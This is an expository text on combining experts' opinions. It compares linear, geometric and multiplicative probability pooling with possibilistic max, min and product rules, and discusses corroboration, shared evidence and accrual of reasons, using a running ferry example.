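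Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, cite Madansky's 1964 theorem that linear pooling has this property only if one source has all the weight, the sources agree on how probable the evidence was, or they agree on how probable the claim is given the evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew do not think this is a decisive objection to averaging, because there is a good reason to change the weights when evidence arrives. A source that gave the evidence a higher probability made a better prediction. In the example, the first source gave the lights a probability of 0.72 and the second gave them 0.64. If the weights change in proportion to these probabilities, from one half each to about 0.53 and 0.47, averaging the updated opinions gives 0.824, the same as pooling before updating. The remaining disagreement is about whether a pooling method should have fixed weights.

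The case for geometric pooling is also incomplete. Dietrich and List note that other methods, whose weights vary systematically with the opinions, are externally Bayesian and preserve unanimity too. Ruling them out requires further technical conditions with little appeal of their own.

Baccelli and Stewart give a different argument for geometric pooling in *Support for Geometric Pooling*. They identify restrictive conditions under which it gives the same result as full Bayesian updating on what the sources know. The sources must share a starting probability function, and each source's evidence must rule out some states without favouring any of the remaining states over another. Suppose the ferry either sailed, stayed in port because of the weather, or stayed in port because of engine trouble, and each state has a starting probability of one third. One source learns that the sea was calm,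 which leaves one half each for sailing and engine trouble. The other learns that the engine was working, which leaves one half each for sailing and bad weather. Each of the two ways of staying in port now has a probability of 0 from one source, so its geometric average is 0 and sailing gets a pooled probability of 1. Bayesian updating on both facts gives the same result, because together they imply that the ferry sailed.

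Linear pooling gives "sailed" a probability of only one half in this case. The min rule, like geometric pooling, makes "sailed" certain. It keeps the lowest possibility degree for each state, so the distributions (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) combine to (1, 0, 0), which makes "sailed" certain to degree 1. When evidence only eliminates states, geometric pooling and the min rule both eliminate every state that any source has eliminated.

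The same example depends on describing the ferry with three states. With only "sailed" and "did not sail", both sources report one half and geometric pooling returns one half. Elkin and Pettigrew give a milder case, in which two forecasters both give "no rain" a probability of one half but disagree about the rest:

| | Heavy rain | Light rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
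| Second forecaster | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Geometric pool | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.515 |

Geometric averages are lower when the sources disagree, so pooling lowers the probability of both kinds of rain and raises that of "no rain", even though neither forecaster gives "no rain" a probability above one half. The usual reply is to pool over the most detailed description of the states that the sources have opinions about. This is clearly right in the ferry example, because the details contain the evidence. It is less convincing for the forecasters, because their disagreement about the kind of rain is hardly a reason to expect a dry day.

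### Multiplicative pooling and Bayesian updating on a report

Unanimity is a reasonable requirement when the sources share all their evidence, but much less so when they don't. Dietrich and List argue that if several experts each have private evidence that raised their probability for a claim from a much lower starting point to 0.9, all the evidence together supports a probability above 0.9.

Easwaran and colleagues approach the problem from the position of a listener who treats another person's stated probability as evidence. By Bayes' theorem, the listener's odds after hearing a report r are

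new odds of A = old odds of A × P(r given A) / P(r given not A).

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. To calculate it, the listener must judge how probable each report would be if the ferry had sailed and if it had not. In one of their examples, a source rounds its probability to the nearest tenth. If the claim is true, the listener expects a report of 0.1 with probability 1/55, 0.2 with probability 2/55, and so on up to 1 with probability 10/55. If the claim is false, the probabilities run the other way, from 10/55 for a report of 0 down to 1/55 for a report of 0.9. A report of 0.8 then has probability 8/55 if the ferry sailed and 2/55 if it did not, so its likelihood ratio is 4. The ratio for a report of 0.6 is 6/4 = 1.5. Each ratio equals the odds implied by the source's reported probability. A listener who starts with even odds and considers the two reports independent given whether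 the ferry sailed arrives at odds of 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1, or a probability of 0.86.

The result depends only on how many times more probable a report of 0.6 is when the ferry sailed than when it did not. As long as that ratio is one and a half, the result stays the same under other expectations, such as that a wary source is much more likely to report 0.6 than 0.9 whether or not the ferry sailed.

The result of Bayesian updating on the ferry reports depends on how the listener assumes the sources behave, because that determines the likelihood ratios. If the first source exaggerates, a report of 0.8 may be only twice as probable when the ferry sailed as when it didn't, and a report of 0.6 from a similar source perhaps 1.2 times as probable. The odds are then 2.4 and the probability is 0.71, close to the result of averaging. If the first report is instead taken at face value and the second source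 is a company spokesman who says 0.6 whether or not the ferry sailed, the second report has a ratio of 1 and the result is 0.80, the same as under the max rule.

Easwaran and colleagues regard full Bayesian updating as the correct standard but recommend multiplication as a shortcut, because the full method requires so many probabilities for what the sources might report. With two yes/no claims and one source whose probabilities are multiples of 0.25, the listener must assign probabilities to 140 combinations of states and reports. With two sources whose probabilities are multiples of 0.1, there are more than 300,000 combinations. A listener who has just met the source has no basis for most of these probabilities.

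Multiplication also has an axiomatic justification. Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative pooling gives the same result whether one source learns something privately before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. If only the first ferry source learns about the harbour lights before pooling, that source's odds rise from 4 to 8 and the pooled odds rise from 6 to 12. The pooled odds would also rise to 12 if the whole group learned about the lights after pooling. Under geometric pooling, the private discovery would multiply the group's odds by only 1.41, the square root of 2.

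The pooled probability of 0.86 is higher than either source's. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a requirement called boundedness, which rules this out. The argument for it is that the range of the members' opinions represents the group's total evidence, so the group has no grounds for going outside that range. Their main counterexample is a case by the philosopher David Christensen that Easwaran and colleagues also use. A doctor is 97% confident in a dosage, and an equally qualified colleague who has worked it out independently is 96% confident. Averaging would make the first doctor slightly less confident after hearing that the colleague agrees. Multiplying the odds, about 32 to 1 and 24 to 1, gives a probability above 0.998. The exact figure depends on the likelihoods, but it is hard to dispute that the doctor's confidence should rise. The max rule keeps the higher of the two reported levels,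 so it avoids the drop but doesn't reinforce the first doctor's confidence.

Whether multiplying opinions gives a result beyond them or between them depends on what the opinions are about. The abstract of *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) describes a result by Dietrich that multiplying opinions about objective chances in effect adds one person's evidence to the other's. Suppose that two people start with no preference among the possible values of the ferry's chance of sailing on a given evening. One then observes 4 sailings in 5 evenings, and the other observes 3 in 5. Multiplying their probabilities for each possible value of the chance gives the same distribution as observing 7 sailings in 10 evenings. The resulting estimate is 0.67, between their separate estimates of 0.71 and 0.57.

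### The starting point

The most serious practical objection to multiplicative pooling is that it needs a starting probability. Easwaran and colleagues describe three friends in Southern California who are planning a day at the beach. All of them know that it is sunny there on 80% of days. If two of them report a probability of 0.8 for sun on Saturday, they have added nothing to what the third already knew, and multiplying the reports would count the same background knowledge three times. The remedy is to divide out the repetitions. For n sources that share a starting probability,

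pooled odds = (product of the sources' odds) / (starting odds)ⁿ⁻¹.

The simple formula is the special case in which the starting odds are even. For the two ferry reports, the pooled odds are 6 divided by the starting odds, which makes a large difference:

| Starting probability of "sailed" | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 |

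If the starting probability is 0.6, the second source has learned nothing that changes the odds, so the combined probability is the first source's 0.8. If the starting probability is 0.8, the first source has learned nothing and the second has found evidence against sailing, so the combined probability is the second source's 0.6. If the starting probability is 0.9, both sources have found evidence against sailing, and the combined probability is 0.4, which is below one half even though both reports are above it.

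The max rule gives 0.8 in every row. *Possibility theory in information fusion* describes possibilistic combination as compatible with the Bayesian approach and identifies the main difference as whether prior knowledge is available. The max rule needs no starting point, which helps a listener who has no good way to choose one. However, it cannot distinguish two sources whose evidence made them more confident from two whose evidence made them less confident.

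The choice of states also affects the starting point. Suppose you have no idea when Bob's birthday is, and Alice tells you it is either 8 April or 9 April, with a probability of one half for each. If you consider only whether it is 8 April, and treat one half as an uninformative report, your probability for that date will stay at 1/365. Easwaran and colleagues call this clearly wrong. Applying the formula to all 365 days gives the right answer of one half, because an uninformative report would then give 1/365 to each day. As with geometric pooling, you can fix the problem by using the detailed states or adjusting the starting odds, but either way someone has to judge which probabilities represent a lack of information.

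### A source that knows nothing

A listener who has heard 0.8 from the first source has no reason to change that figure after asking someone who has never heard of the ferry. The max rule keeps the certainty at 0.8. Multiplicative pooling with even starting odds also leaves the probability at 0.8, because multiplying by the second source's odds of 1 changes nothing. Linear pooling lowers the probability to 0.65, and nine such ignorant sources would lower it to 0.53.

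Averaging can deal with ignorant sources by giving them a weight of 0, provided the listener knows which sources are ignorant. The listener can't tell this from a reported probability of one half, since it could also come from someone who knows that the operator tossed a coin to decide. The listener therefore has to get the weights from somewhere other than the reports.

Multiplicative pooling has a related difficulty, because a probability of 0.5 is neutral only if the starting point was 0.5. If the ferry normally sails on nine evenings out of ten, someone who knows this and now says 0.5 must have found strong evidence against a sailing, and the corrected formula treats the report as such evidence. That is a mistake if the person does not know how often the ferry sails.

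A certainty level of 0 in both "sailed" and "did not sail" avoids both problems, because it is neutral whatever else the listener knows. But possibility theory represents a known even chance the same way as ignorance, so the max rule would also leave the first source's 0.8 unchanged after a report from the person who knows about the coin. A listener who learned about the coin might well wonder why the first source was so confident.

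### The possibilistic counterpart of averaging

If the pooled probability of a claim may depend only on the sources' probabilities for that claim, pooling must be linear. The same restriction on possibility degrees leads to a different family of rules, which does not include the max rule.

Averaging the degrees of possibility that two sources give each claim can violate the law for "or", which requires the possibility of "A or B" to equal the higher of the possibilities of A and B. Suppose the first source gives A 0.8 and B 0, and the second gives A 0 and B 0.6. By the same law, they give "A or B" 0.8 and 0.6. The averages are 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.7 for "A or B", but the law requires 0.4 for "A or B".

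The same kind of example shows which functions succeed. Let the degrees be x and 0 for A, and 0 and y for B. Then "A or B" has the degrees x and y, and the law for "or" requires

f(x, y) = max(f(x, 0), f(0, y)).

The first term depends only on the first source and the second only on the second source. Every admissible function therefore adjusts each source's degree separately, in a way that never reverses the order of two degrees, and then keeps the highest result. One natural choice is the weighted maximum, which caps each source's degree at that source's weight:

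Π(A) = max(min(w₁, Π₁(A)), …, min(wₙ, Πₙ(A))),

where the highest weight is 1. With both weights at 1, this is the disjunctive rule, which makes "sailed" certain to degree 0.6. If the second source's weight falls to 0.3, the possibility of "did not sail" becomes 0.3 and the certainty becomes 0.7. At a weight of 0.2 or below, the second source no longer affects the result, and the certainty is 0.8. Like a weighted average, the weighted maximum moves between the two reports as the weights change. With full weight for both sources, though, it settles on the lower certainty.

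Dubois and colleagues connect the disjunctive rule to averaging more directly, using frequencies like those in the harbour logs. They represent each set of frequencies by the most informative possibility distribution compatible with it. This is (1, 0.2) for the log in which the ferry sailed on 80% of evenings and (1, 0.4) for the log with 60%, the same two distributions as in the original reports. If both logs are lost and only the percentages remain, the combined frequency is still a weighted average of 0.8 and 0.6, but the weights are unknown because they depend on how many evenings each log covered.

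The disjunctive rule gives (1, 0.4), which means that the combined frequency is at least 0.6, whatever the weights are. Dubois and colleagues prove that no more informative possibility distribution covers all the weighted averages. The min rule would give (1, 0.2), which raises the lower bound to 0.8, but that bound is false unless the second log has zero weight. When reports are averaged because they describe different samples, the disjunctive rule is the possibilistic method to use, and the max rule for certainty levels is a mistake.

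### Lower bounds and estimates

The max rule makes sense when the certainty levels are read as lower bounds on a probability rather than estimates of it. Certainties of 0.8 and 0.6 that the ferry sailed then mean that the probability is at least 0.8 and at least 0.6. A person who accepts both reports must choose a probability of at least 0.8, which is the lower bound the max rule gives.

If the same numbers are point estimates, the sources contradict each other, because no probability equals both 0.8 and 0.6. The listener has to compromise between the reports, treat them as evidence, or leave the matter open. Averaging gives a compromise of 0.70, but if the reports are lower bounds, 0.70 violates the first source's bound. On a yes/no question with agreeing sources, the max rule intersects the constraints, while averaging takes the midpoint of the estimates. Multiplicative pooling gives 0.86,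 which satisfies both bounds, but neither bound implies it.

| What the reports mean | First source | Second source | What both allow | What at least one allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bounds | 0.8 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 |
| Point estimates | 0.8 | 0.6 | nothing | 0.8 or 0.6 |

When the reports are estimates, a group can leave the matter open by adopting the whole interval between them, an option Elkin and Pettigrew discuss. For the ferry, the interval runs from 0.6 to 0.8. Its ends again work as prices, so the group would pay at most 0.6 for a ticket on "sailed" and would sell one for no less than 0.8. No member thinks that the group is overpaying or selling too cheaply. A group that averages its opinions would buy or sell at 0.70, which the second source considers too much to pay and the first considers too little to accept.

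A group that followed the max rule would pay up to 0.8 for the ticket. The second source would object to that price if 0.6 were its estimate of the ticket's value. But if 0.6 is only a lower bound, the source has not ruled out a value of 0.8 and has no reason to object to a better-informed colleague's price.

This match between the max rule and the intersection of intervals holds for agreeing reports on a yes/no question, but not in general. Miranda and colleagues show that the exact bounds on the intersection of the credal sets represented by two possibility distributions may not form a possibility measure. In the earlier example, where one source is certain of A to degree 0.8 and the other of B to degree 0.7, the min rule gives "A and B" a certainty of 0.7. Intersecting the credal sets guarantees it a probability of only 0.5, because A may be false with probability 0.2 and B with probability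 0.3.

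## Repeated reports and corroboration

Suppose ten people report that the ferry sailed, each at a level of 0.6. The max rule gives 0.6, the highest level reported. Linear and geometric pooling also give 0.6, because any average of ten equal numbers is that number. Multiplicative pooling, which is equivalent to Bayesian updating on independent reports starting from even odds, multiplies together ten odds of 1.5 to 1. This gives odds of about 58 to 1, or a probability of about 0.98.

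The right answer depends on how the ten people formed their opinions. If each watched the harbour through fog from a different place, ten weak observations agree, and 0.98 is reasonable. If only one watched and the other nine repeated what that person said, there was only one observation, and the right answer is 0.6. Accepting 0.98 would then mean betting at 58 to 1 on evidence that justifies only 3 to 2.

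### Evidence that is partly shared

Most groups of sources fall between these two cases. Suppose all ten people read the same weather forecast, which was 1.2 times as probable if the ferry sailed as if it did not. Each person also made a separate observation with a likelihood ratio of 1.25. Starting from even odds, each person reaches odds of 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5, or a probability of 0.6.

A listener who knows all this should count the forecast once and each of the ten observations once, if the forecast and observations are all independent given whether the ferry sailed. The combined odds are then 1.2 × 1.25¹⁰ = 11.2, or a probability of 0.92. Multiplying the ten reported odds gives 57.7, which counts the forecast ten times. As with a shared starting probability, the listener can correct this by dividing by 1.2⁹ to remove the nine extra copies of the forecast.

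In every row of the table below, all ten people report 0.6, but the strength of the shared forecast varies.

| Likelihood ratio of the shared forecast | Likelihood ratio of each private observation | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.50 | 0.98 |
| 1.1 | 1.36 | 0.96 |
| 1.2 | 1.25 | 0.92 |
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 0.84 |
| 1.4 | 1.07 | 0.74 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

In the last row, everyone read a very favourable forecast and then privately saw something that counted slightly against a sailing. Each person still thinks the ferry probably sailed, but the ten private observations together outweigh the forecast. The correct probability can therefore be below 0.6, and it can also exceed 0.98 if the shared evidence counts against the claim and the private evidence supports it.

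A listener often does not know whether the sources copied one another. Suppose ten people each say whether the ferry sailed, and each is right 60% of the time. The listener starts from even odds and thinks there is a 99% chance that the ten are independent and a 1% chance that they are all repeating one person. If they are independent, the probability that all ten say "sailed" is 0.0060 if the ferry sailed and 0.0001 if it did not. If they are repeating one person, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Weighting these by 99% and 1% gives a probability of 0.0120 for ten reports of "sailed" if the ferry sailed and 0.0041 if it did not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2.9, which raises the probability that the ferry sailed from 0.5 to 0.74.

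A 1% suspicion of copying thus removes most of the corroboration. Ten independent people who are so often wrong would rarely all agree, so their agreement raises the probability of copying from 1% to 62%. If the listener's initial suspicion is 10%, the probability that the ferry sailed falls to 0.62. A Bayesian who takes copying seriously can therefore get close to the max rule's figure without adopting that rule.

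### Idempotent rules and reinforcement rules

Benferhat and colleagues classify rules by how they combine the possibility degrees a and b that two sources give the same state. A rule is idempotent if it returns a when both sources give a. It is a reinforcement rule if the combined degree is lower than both a and b whenever both are strictly between 0 and 1. If two sources each give "did not sail" a possibility of 0.4, a reinforcement rule gives it less than 0.4, which raises the certainty of "sailed" above 0.6. A reinforcement rule is progressive if it returns 0 only when at least one source gave 0.

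If a combination rule is idempotent and associative, adding the same report many times has the same effect as adding it once. Associativity means that the grouping of the reports makes no difference, so one can combine the copies with each other first, and idempotence reduces them to a single report.

The min rule is associative, but averaging all the reports with equal weights is not. The average is 0.6 when every source reports 0.6, but repeating a report changes the average if another source reports a different level. The last column of the table shows the effect when one source reports 0.8 and a second source's report of 0.6 arrives nine times.

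| Method | Ten reports of 0.6 | One report of 0.8 and nine of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Max rule | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Linear pooling | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Geometric pooling | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Multiplicative pooling | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Product rule | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

Linear pooling gave 0.70 with a single report of 0.6, so the eight extra copies lower the result by 0.08. The max rule gives 0.80 in both cases.

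No other rule that works state by state ignores both repeated reports and sources with no information. Suppose that a rule is idempotent, that raising a source's degree never lowers the result, and that a source with no information, which gives every state a possibility of 1, leaves the other source's degrees unchanged. Let a and b be two degrees, with a ≤ b. Combining a with b gives at least as much as combining a with a, which gives a, and at most as much as combining a with 1, which also gives a. The result is therefore a, as under the min rule. Anyone who wants corroboration to count has to give up idempotence or let sources with no information affect the result.

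### What the product rule rewards

The product rule gives up idempotence. It multiplies the sources' possibility degrees state by state and rescales the results so that the highest is 1. The two ferry reports, (1, 0.2) and (1, 0.4), combine to (1, 0.08), which makes "sailed" certain to degree 0.92. When all sources support the same answer to a yes/no question, the formula is

N(A) = 1 − (1 − α₁) × … × (1 − αₙ).

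For ten reports of 0.6, the possibility of "did not sail" is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001, so the certainty of "sailed" is about 0.9999.

This is higher than the Bayesian figure of 0.98 because a certainty of 0.6, unlike a probability of 0.6, contains no evidence against the claim. A source with a certainty of 0.6 is like a messenger who has a 60% chance of bringing correct news that the ferry sailed, and otherwise brings no news. The combined certainty that the ferry sailed is the probability that at least one messenger brings news, which is 1 − 0.4¹⁰ if the ten messengers are independent.

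The product rule can also strengthen claims that no source states. In an example from Benferhat and colleagues, one source is certain of A to degree 0.5 and another is certain of B to degree 0.6. The product rule keeps these levels for A and B but makes "A or B" certain to degree 0.8, compared with 0.6 under the min rule. The increase is reasonable if the sources are independent, because either source's report is enough to establish "A or B".

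Benferhat and colleagues prove that under a progressive reinforcement rule, such as the product rule, enough repetition can make a claim prevail over opposition. Suppose the harbour master is certain to degree 0.95 that the ferry did not sail, while a rumour supports "sailed" to degree 0.6. Before rescaling, the product rule gives "sailed" a possibility of 0.05 and "did not sail" a possibility of 0.4. Each repetition of the rumour multiplies the possibility of "did not sail" by 0.4. After three reports of the rumour, that possibility is 0.064 and the harbour master's view still prevails. After four, it is 0.026 and the result favours "sailed".

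The theorem excludes claims that contradict something another source holds with complete certainty. If the harbour master were certain to degree 1 that the ferry had not sailed, "sailed" would have a possibility of 0, and repetition could not raise it. Under the min rule, "did not sail" stays at 0.4 however often people repeat the rumour. This is appropriate when many people pass on the same rumour, but not when four people each saw the ferry leave.

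A reinforcing rule without the progressive property can turn uncertain reports into complete certainty. One such rule adds the certainty levels and caps the total at 1, so the ferry reports of 0.8 and 0.6 produce complete certainty. Benferhat and colleagues show that this rule gives no useful conclusion if two sources support a claim at 0.8 and two oppose it at 0.7, because each pair reduces the possibility of the other side's answer to 0, leaving neither answer possible.

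### A derivation of the product rule

The product rule also has a theoretical justification. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026), in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, ask how someone with a prior possibility distribution π should update it on evidence with a likelihood L, which grades how well each state fits the evidence. Two separate arguments lead them to the same formula:

new π(s) = π(s) × L(s) / (the highest value of π × L in any state).

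This is Bayes' theorem with a maximum in place of the sum. If a person starts with the distribution (1, 1) and treats the two ferry reports as likelihoods, it gives (1, 0.08), the same result as the product rule.

The first argument uses a measure of the information in a possibility degree. A degree of 1 contains none, and lower degrees contain more. If independent pieces of information give a state the degrees a and b, their combination gives it ab, and their amounts of information add. The only continuous measures with these properties are multiples of −log a. With natural logarithms, the first ferry source provides 1.61 units of information against "did not sail" and the second provides 0.92. The total is 2.53 units, which corresponds to a possibility of 0.08.

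Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif then require that updating neither lose nor create information in any state. The output includes both the posterior distribution and the degree to which prior and evidence are compatible, which rescaling would otherwise discard. Only the product formula meets the requirement. A rule loses information if it gives higher possibilities than the formula and creates information if it gives lower ones. By this standard, the min rule, which gives "did not sail" a possibility of 0.2, loses the second source's 0.92 units of information.

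The second argument represents evidence by a loss, which is a penalty on each state. Its main axiom is that updating on one loss and then another must give the same result as updating once on their sum. Other axioms require that a higher loss lower a state's possibility, and that a loss shared equally by all states change nothing. When there are at least three states, the axioms imply that updating multiplies a state's possibility by e^(−wℓ), where ℓ is the state's loss and w is a positive number that measures the strength of the evidence. The axioms do not determine the value of w.

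Both arguments depend on the assumption that separate pieces of evidence add up. Under the main axiom, using the same ferry report twice doubles its penalty, so the possibility of "did not sail" must fall again. An idempotent rule cannot satisfy this axiom. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif acknowledge that their derivation depends on multiplying independent information, and that starting from the minimum would lead to a different update. They also warn that users must check for overlap between sources, because beliefs can otherwise become too concentrated. The derivation therefore supports the product rule for sources known to be independent, but it can't establish that any particular sources are independent.

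### Preventing double counting with exponents

If people know in advance which information they share, they can divide it among themselves before multiplying their possibility distributions. *Decentralised possibilistic inference with applications to target tracking* (Houssineau, Cai and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to networks of sensors that exchange information without a central computer. It proves that, for any w between 0 and 1, one can split a possibility distribution π into πʷ and π¹⁻ʷ, whose product is π.

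If ten people hold copies of one report that gives "did not sail" a possibility of 0.4, each can pass on 0.4 to the power of one tenth, which is about 0.91. Multiplying the ten values gives 0.4 again, so "sailed" is certain to degree 0.6. If each person passed on the full 0.4, the product would make "sailed" certain to degree 0.9999. The exponents prevent this double counting because they sum to 1.

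When people share only some of their information, only the shared part needs splitting. Suppose each person's possibility of 0.4 for "did not sail" is the product of 0.5 from a shared forecast and 0.8 from a private observation. Each of the ten people then contributes 0.5 raised to the power 1/10, multiplied by the full 0.8. Multiplying the ten contributions gives 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.054, which makes "sailed" certain to degree 0.95.

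Sources can share assumptions as well as observations. In an example from Houssineau and colleagues, two sensors correctly divide the information about an object's last position, then each predicts its next position using the same model of how it moves. Combining the predictions counts the model twice and makes the predicted position look too precise. If the sensors hold equal shares, and the position and the model each have a precision of 1, the combined precision is 2/3 instead of 1/2. Splitting the model between the sensors with exponents that sum to 1 removes the error.

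This method requires a record of where the information came from. Without one, the recipient does not know which exponents to use, and giving every report an equal share can waste independent evidence. For example, with an exponent of one half for each ferry report, the possibility of "did not sail" is the square root of 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.28. The certainty of "sailed" falls to 0.72, below the first source's 0.8, because the rule has become a geometric average. The recipient also cannot tell from the reports how strong they are. As Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif put it, "one cannot learn how well one knows something".

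### Idempotence when the dependence is unknown

A listener who trusts the sources but does not know how they are related can look for the certainty level that holds under every possible relation. In the messenger picture, the first source has a 0.8 probability of bringing news that the ferry sailed, and the second has a 0.6 probability. The probability that at least one brings the news depends on how often both are silent.

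| Relation between the two sources | Neither brings news | Certainty of "sailed" |
|---|---|---|
| The second is silent whenever the first is | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| They are independent | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| The second always brings news when the first is silent | 0 | 1.00 |

The max rule gives the lowest of these figures. A listener who adopts 0.80 may be too cautious but never claims more certainty than the reports guarantee. The same reasoning gives 0.6 for the ten sources, because all ten might be silent on the same occasions. The guarantee holds only if any news a messenger brings is correct and silence is not evidence against the claim. It does not apply to the earlier Bayesian case, where the private observations counted against a sailing and ten reports of 0.6 justified a probability of only 0.10.

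Destercke and Dubois (2011), in *Idempotent Conjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, defend idempotence on similar grounds. They consider it unrealistic to assume that we usually know how sources depend on one another. They instead use the principle of least commitment, whose possibilistic version is minimum specificity. When two possibly dependent sources supply the same information, an idempotent rule satisfies this principle by leaving the information unchanged.

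They try to extend the min rule from possibility distributions to belief functions. A belief function distributes a total weight of 1 over sets of states, and the weight on a set is the probability of knowing only that the true state is in that set. The certainty of a claim is the total weight on sets in which every state makes the claim true. Each messenger in the ferry example corresponds to a simple belief function, with some weight on "sailed" and the rest on the set of both states. A belief function is equivalent to a possibility distribution if its sets are nested, so that each contains the next smaller one. The possibility of a state is then the total weight of the sets that contain it.

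One can calculate these totals for any belief function, but if the sets are not nested, the totals omit some information. Suppose again that the ferry sailed, stayed in port because of the weather, or stayed in port because of engine trouble. One belief function puts half its weight on "sailed" and half on the set of all three states. Another puts half on "sailed or weather" and half on "sailed or engine trouble". Both give totals of 1 for sailing and 0.5 for each of the other states, but "sailed" is certain to degree 0.5 under the first and 0 under the second.

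The natural extension of the min rule would require each state's combined total to be the lower of its totals from the two sources, but this is sometimes impossible. Suppose one source puts half its weight on "sailed" and half on "weather", while another puts half on "sailed or weather" and half on "engine trouble". The lower totals are 0.5 for "sailed" and 0.5 for "weather", which together require a weight of 1. But the second source's engine-trouble half is incompatible with both states, so a combination that intersects the sources' sets can leave them a total weight of only 0.5.

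Destercke and Dubois conclude that the extension is not always possible unless one accepts a whole family of belief functions as the result, which they consider impractical. They therefore choose, from the least committed results, those whose sets have the largest average size, with each set counted in proportion to its weight. The simple rule of keeping the lowest degree does not apply to belief functions in general, although the case for caution does.

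### Whether reasons add up

Philosophers have debated the same question without using possibility distributions. *Coping with Ethical Uncertainty* (Welch, 2017) summarises Nicholas Rescher's theory of plausible reasoning, which grades a claim by the reliability of the sources that support it. These sources can be people, memory, tradition or a principle such as simplicity. If sources with reliabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 support the same claim, its plausibility is normally 0.7. Ten sources, each with a reliability of 0.6, would therefore give it a plausibility of 0.6. Rescher's rule takes a maximum, as the max rule does, but it uses one reliability for each source, whereas a source in possibility theory can be more certain of one claim than of another.

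The philosopher John Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, explains why a second reason might add nothing. His theory concerns defeasible arguments, which support a conclusion but can fail when more information arrives. As with proofs in possibilistic logic, an argument is as strong as its weakest premise or step, and a conclusion supported by several undefeated arguments is only as strong as the strongest of them. Wei and Prakken, in *An analysis of critical-link semantics with variable degrees of justification*, restate this maximum rule but criticize another part of the theory, its treatment of counterarguments.

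If Brown says that the president of Fredonia has been assassinated, that is a reason to believe it, and Pollock admits that the case seems stronger if Smith says so too. But the inference from Brown's word alone relies on the probability that a claim is true when one person asserts it, while the inference from both statements relies on the probability that a claim is true when two people assert it. According to Pollock, the second inference is therefore a new argument, not the sum of two old ones. Which probability is higher depends on the community. The second may be higher if people speak independently, but lower if they tend to back each other up only when they are making things up.

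The ferry example shows how far apart the probabilities can be. Suppose the ferry sailed on 50 of 100 evenings, and each of two people said "sailed" on 30 of the evenings when it sailed and on 20 of the evenings when it didn't. Either person's word alone then gives a probability of 30/50, or 0.6, that the ferry sailed.

| Relation between the two people | Both said "sailed" and it did | Both said "sailed" and it did not | Probability when both say so |
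|---|---|---|---|
| They err independently | 18 evenings | 8 evenings | 0.69 |
| One repeats the other | 30 evenings | 20 evenings | 0.60 |
| They agree mainly on fabrications | 12 evenings | 18 evenings | 0.40 |

No formula that uses only the two figures of 0.6 can produce all three answers. This is a strong argument against a universal rule of reinforcement, and an equally strong one against a universal maximum. If Pollock took the strongest available argument in the last row, the two single-witness arguments would give 0.6, but the correct figure is 0.40.

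Pollock's theory avoids this mistake because it requires an inference from a statistic to use the most specific information available. Someone who knows the probability for joint testimony can no longer rely on a different probability for a single witness. Only the argument from joint testimony remains, and its probability of 0.40 is too low to support the claim, since Pollock requires more than 0.5. The maximum rule matters only when several arguments remain and nobody knows how reliable their combination is. Pollock doesn't prove that the rule is right in that situation, but he observes that every apparent counterexample he considered involved a new argument like the one from joint testimony. The principle of least commitment gives a better reason to take the maximum there.

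Verheij (1999), in *Accrual of arguments in defeasible argumentation*, answers Pollock with a legal example. John has robbed someone, which is a reason to punish him, but a judge decides against it because John is a first offender. The judge would decide the same way if John had injured someone instead. If John has both robbed and injured someone, however, the judge may decide to punish him, because the two reasons together can outweigh his being a first offender. Verheij argues that these remain two separate reasons for one conclusion, and that merging them into a composite argument obscures this. His formal system therefore allows a group of arguments to defeat an argument that would defeat each of them separately.

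The example concerns what to do, and Pollock accepts that reasons for action usually add up. An example about belief would be a better test. Suppose that two independent people each give a probability of 0.6 that the ferry sailed, while a third gives 0.65 that it did not. Neither of the first two reports alone outweighs the third, but together they support "sailed" at 0.69. Verheij would say that the first two arguments jointly defeat the third, while Pollock would say that a new argument from joint testimony defeats it. They disagree more about how to describe the reasoning than about what to believe, since both conclude that the ferry probably sailed and both need to know that the two people are independent.

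The description does matter when someone challenges a witness. Prakken, in *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning*, considers systems that have a separate rule for each combination of reasons. If two witnesses testify, the rule for two witnesses replaces the rules for one. If one of them, Bob, then turns out to be unreliable, an objection to the single-witness rule has no effect, because that rule is no longer in use. The challenger has to repeat the objection for every combination that includes Bob, and with ten witnesses there are 512 such combinations.

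Prakken proposes testing each reason separately and combining only those that survive. In one of his examples, Andy, Bob, Carl and Derek support a claim, while Emily and Fanny deny it. Andy and Derek conferred beforehand, and Fanny has lied in earlier testimony. Excluding these three leaves Bob and Carl to be weighed against Emily. This approach matches the way people argue about witnesses better than a long list of composite rules does.

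Prakken agrees with Pollock that a combination of reasons can be weaker than its parts, as when two witnesses belong to a group whose members mostly confirm each other's false statements. Similarly, a runner may dislike heat and dislike rain but find rain on a hot day pleasant. Prakken concludes that one cannot in general calculate the strength of a combination from the strengths of its parts, so his system requires that strength to be supplied separately. His reply improves on Pollock's handling of unreliable witnesses, but it does not restore a general rule that more reasons make a stronger case.

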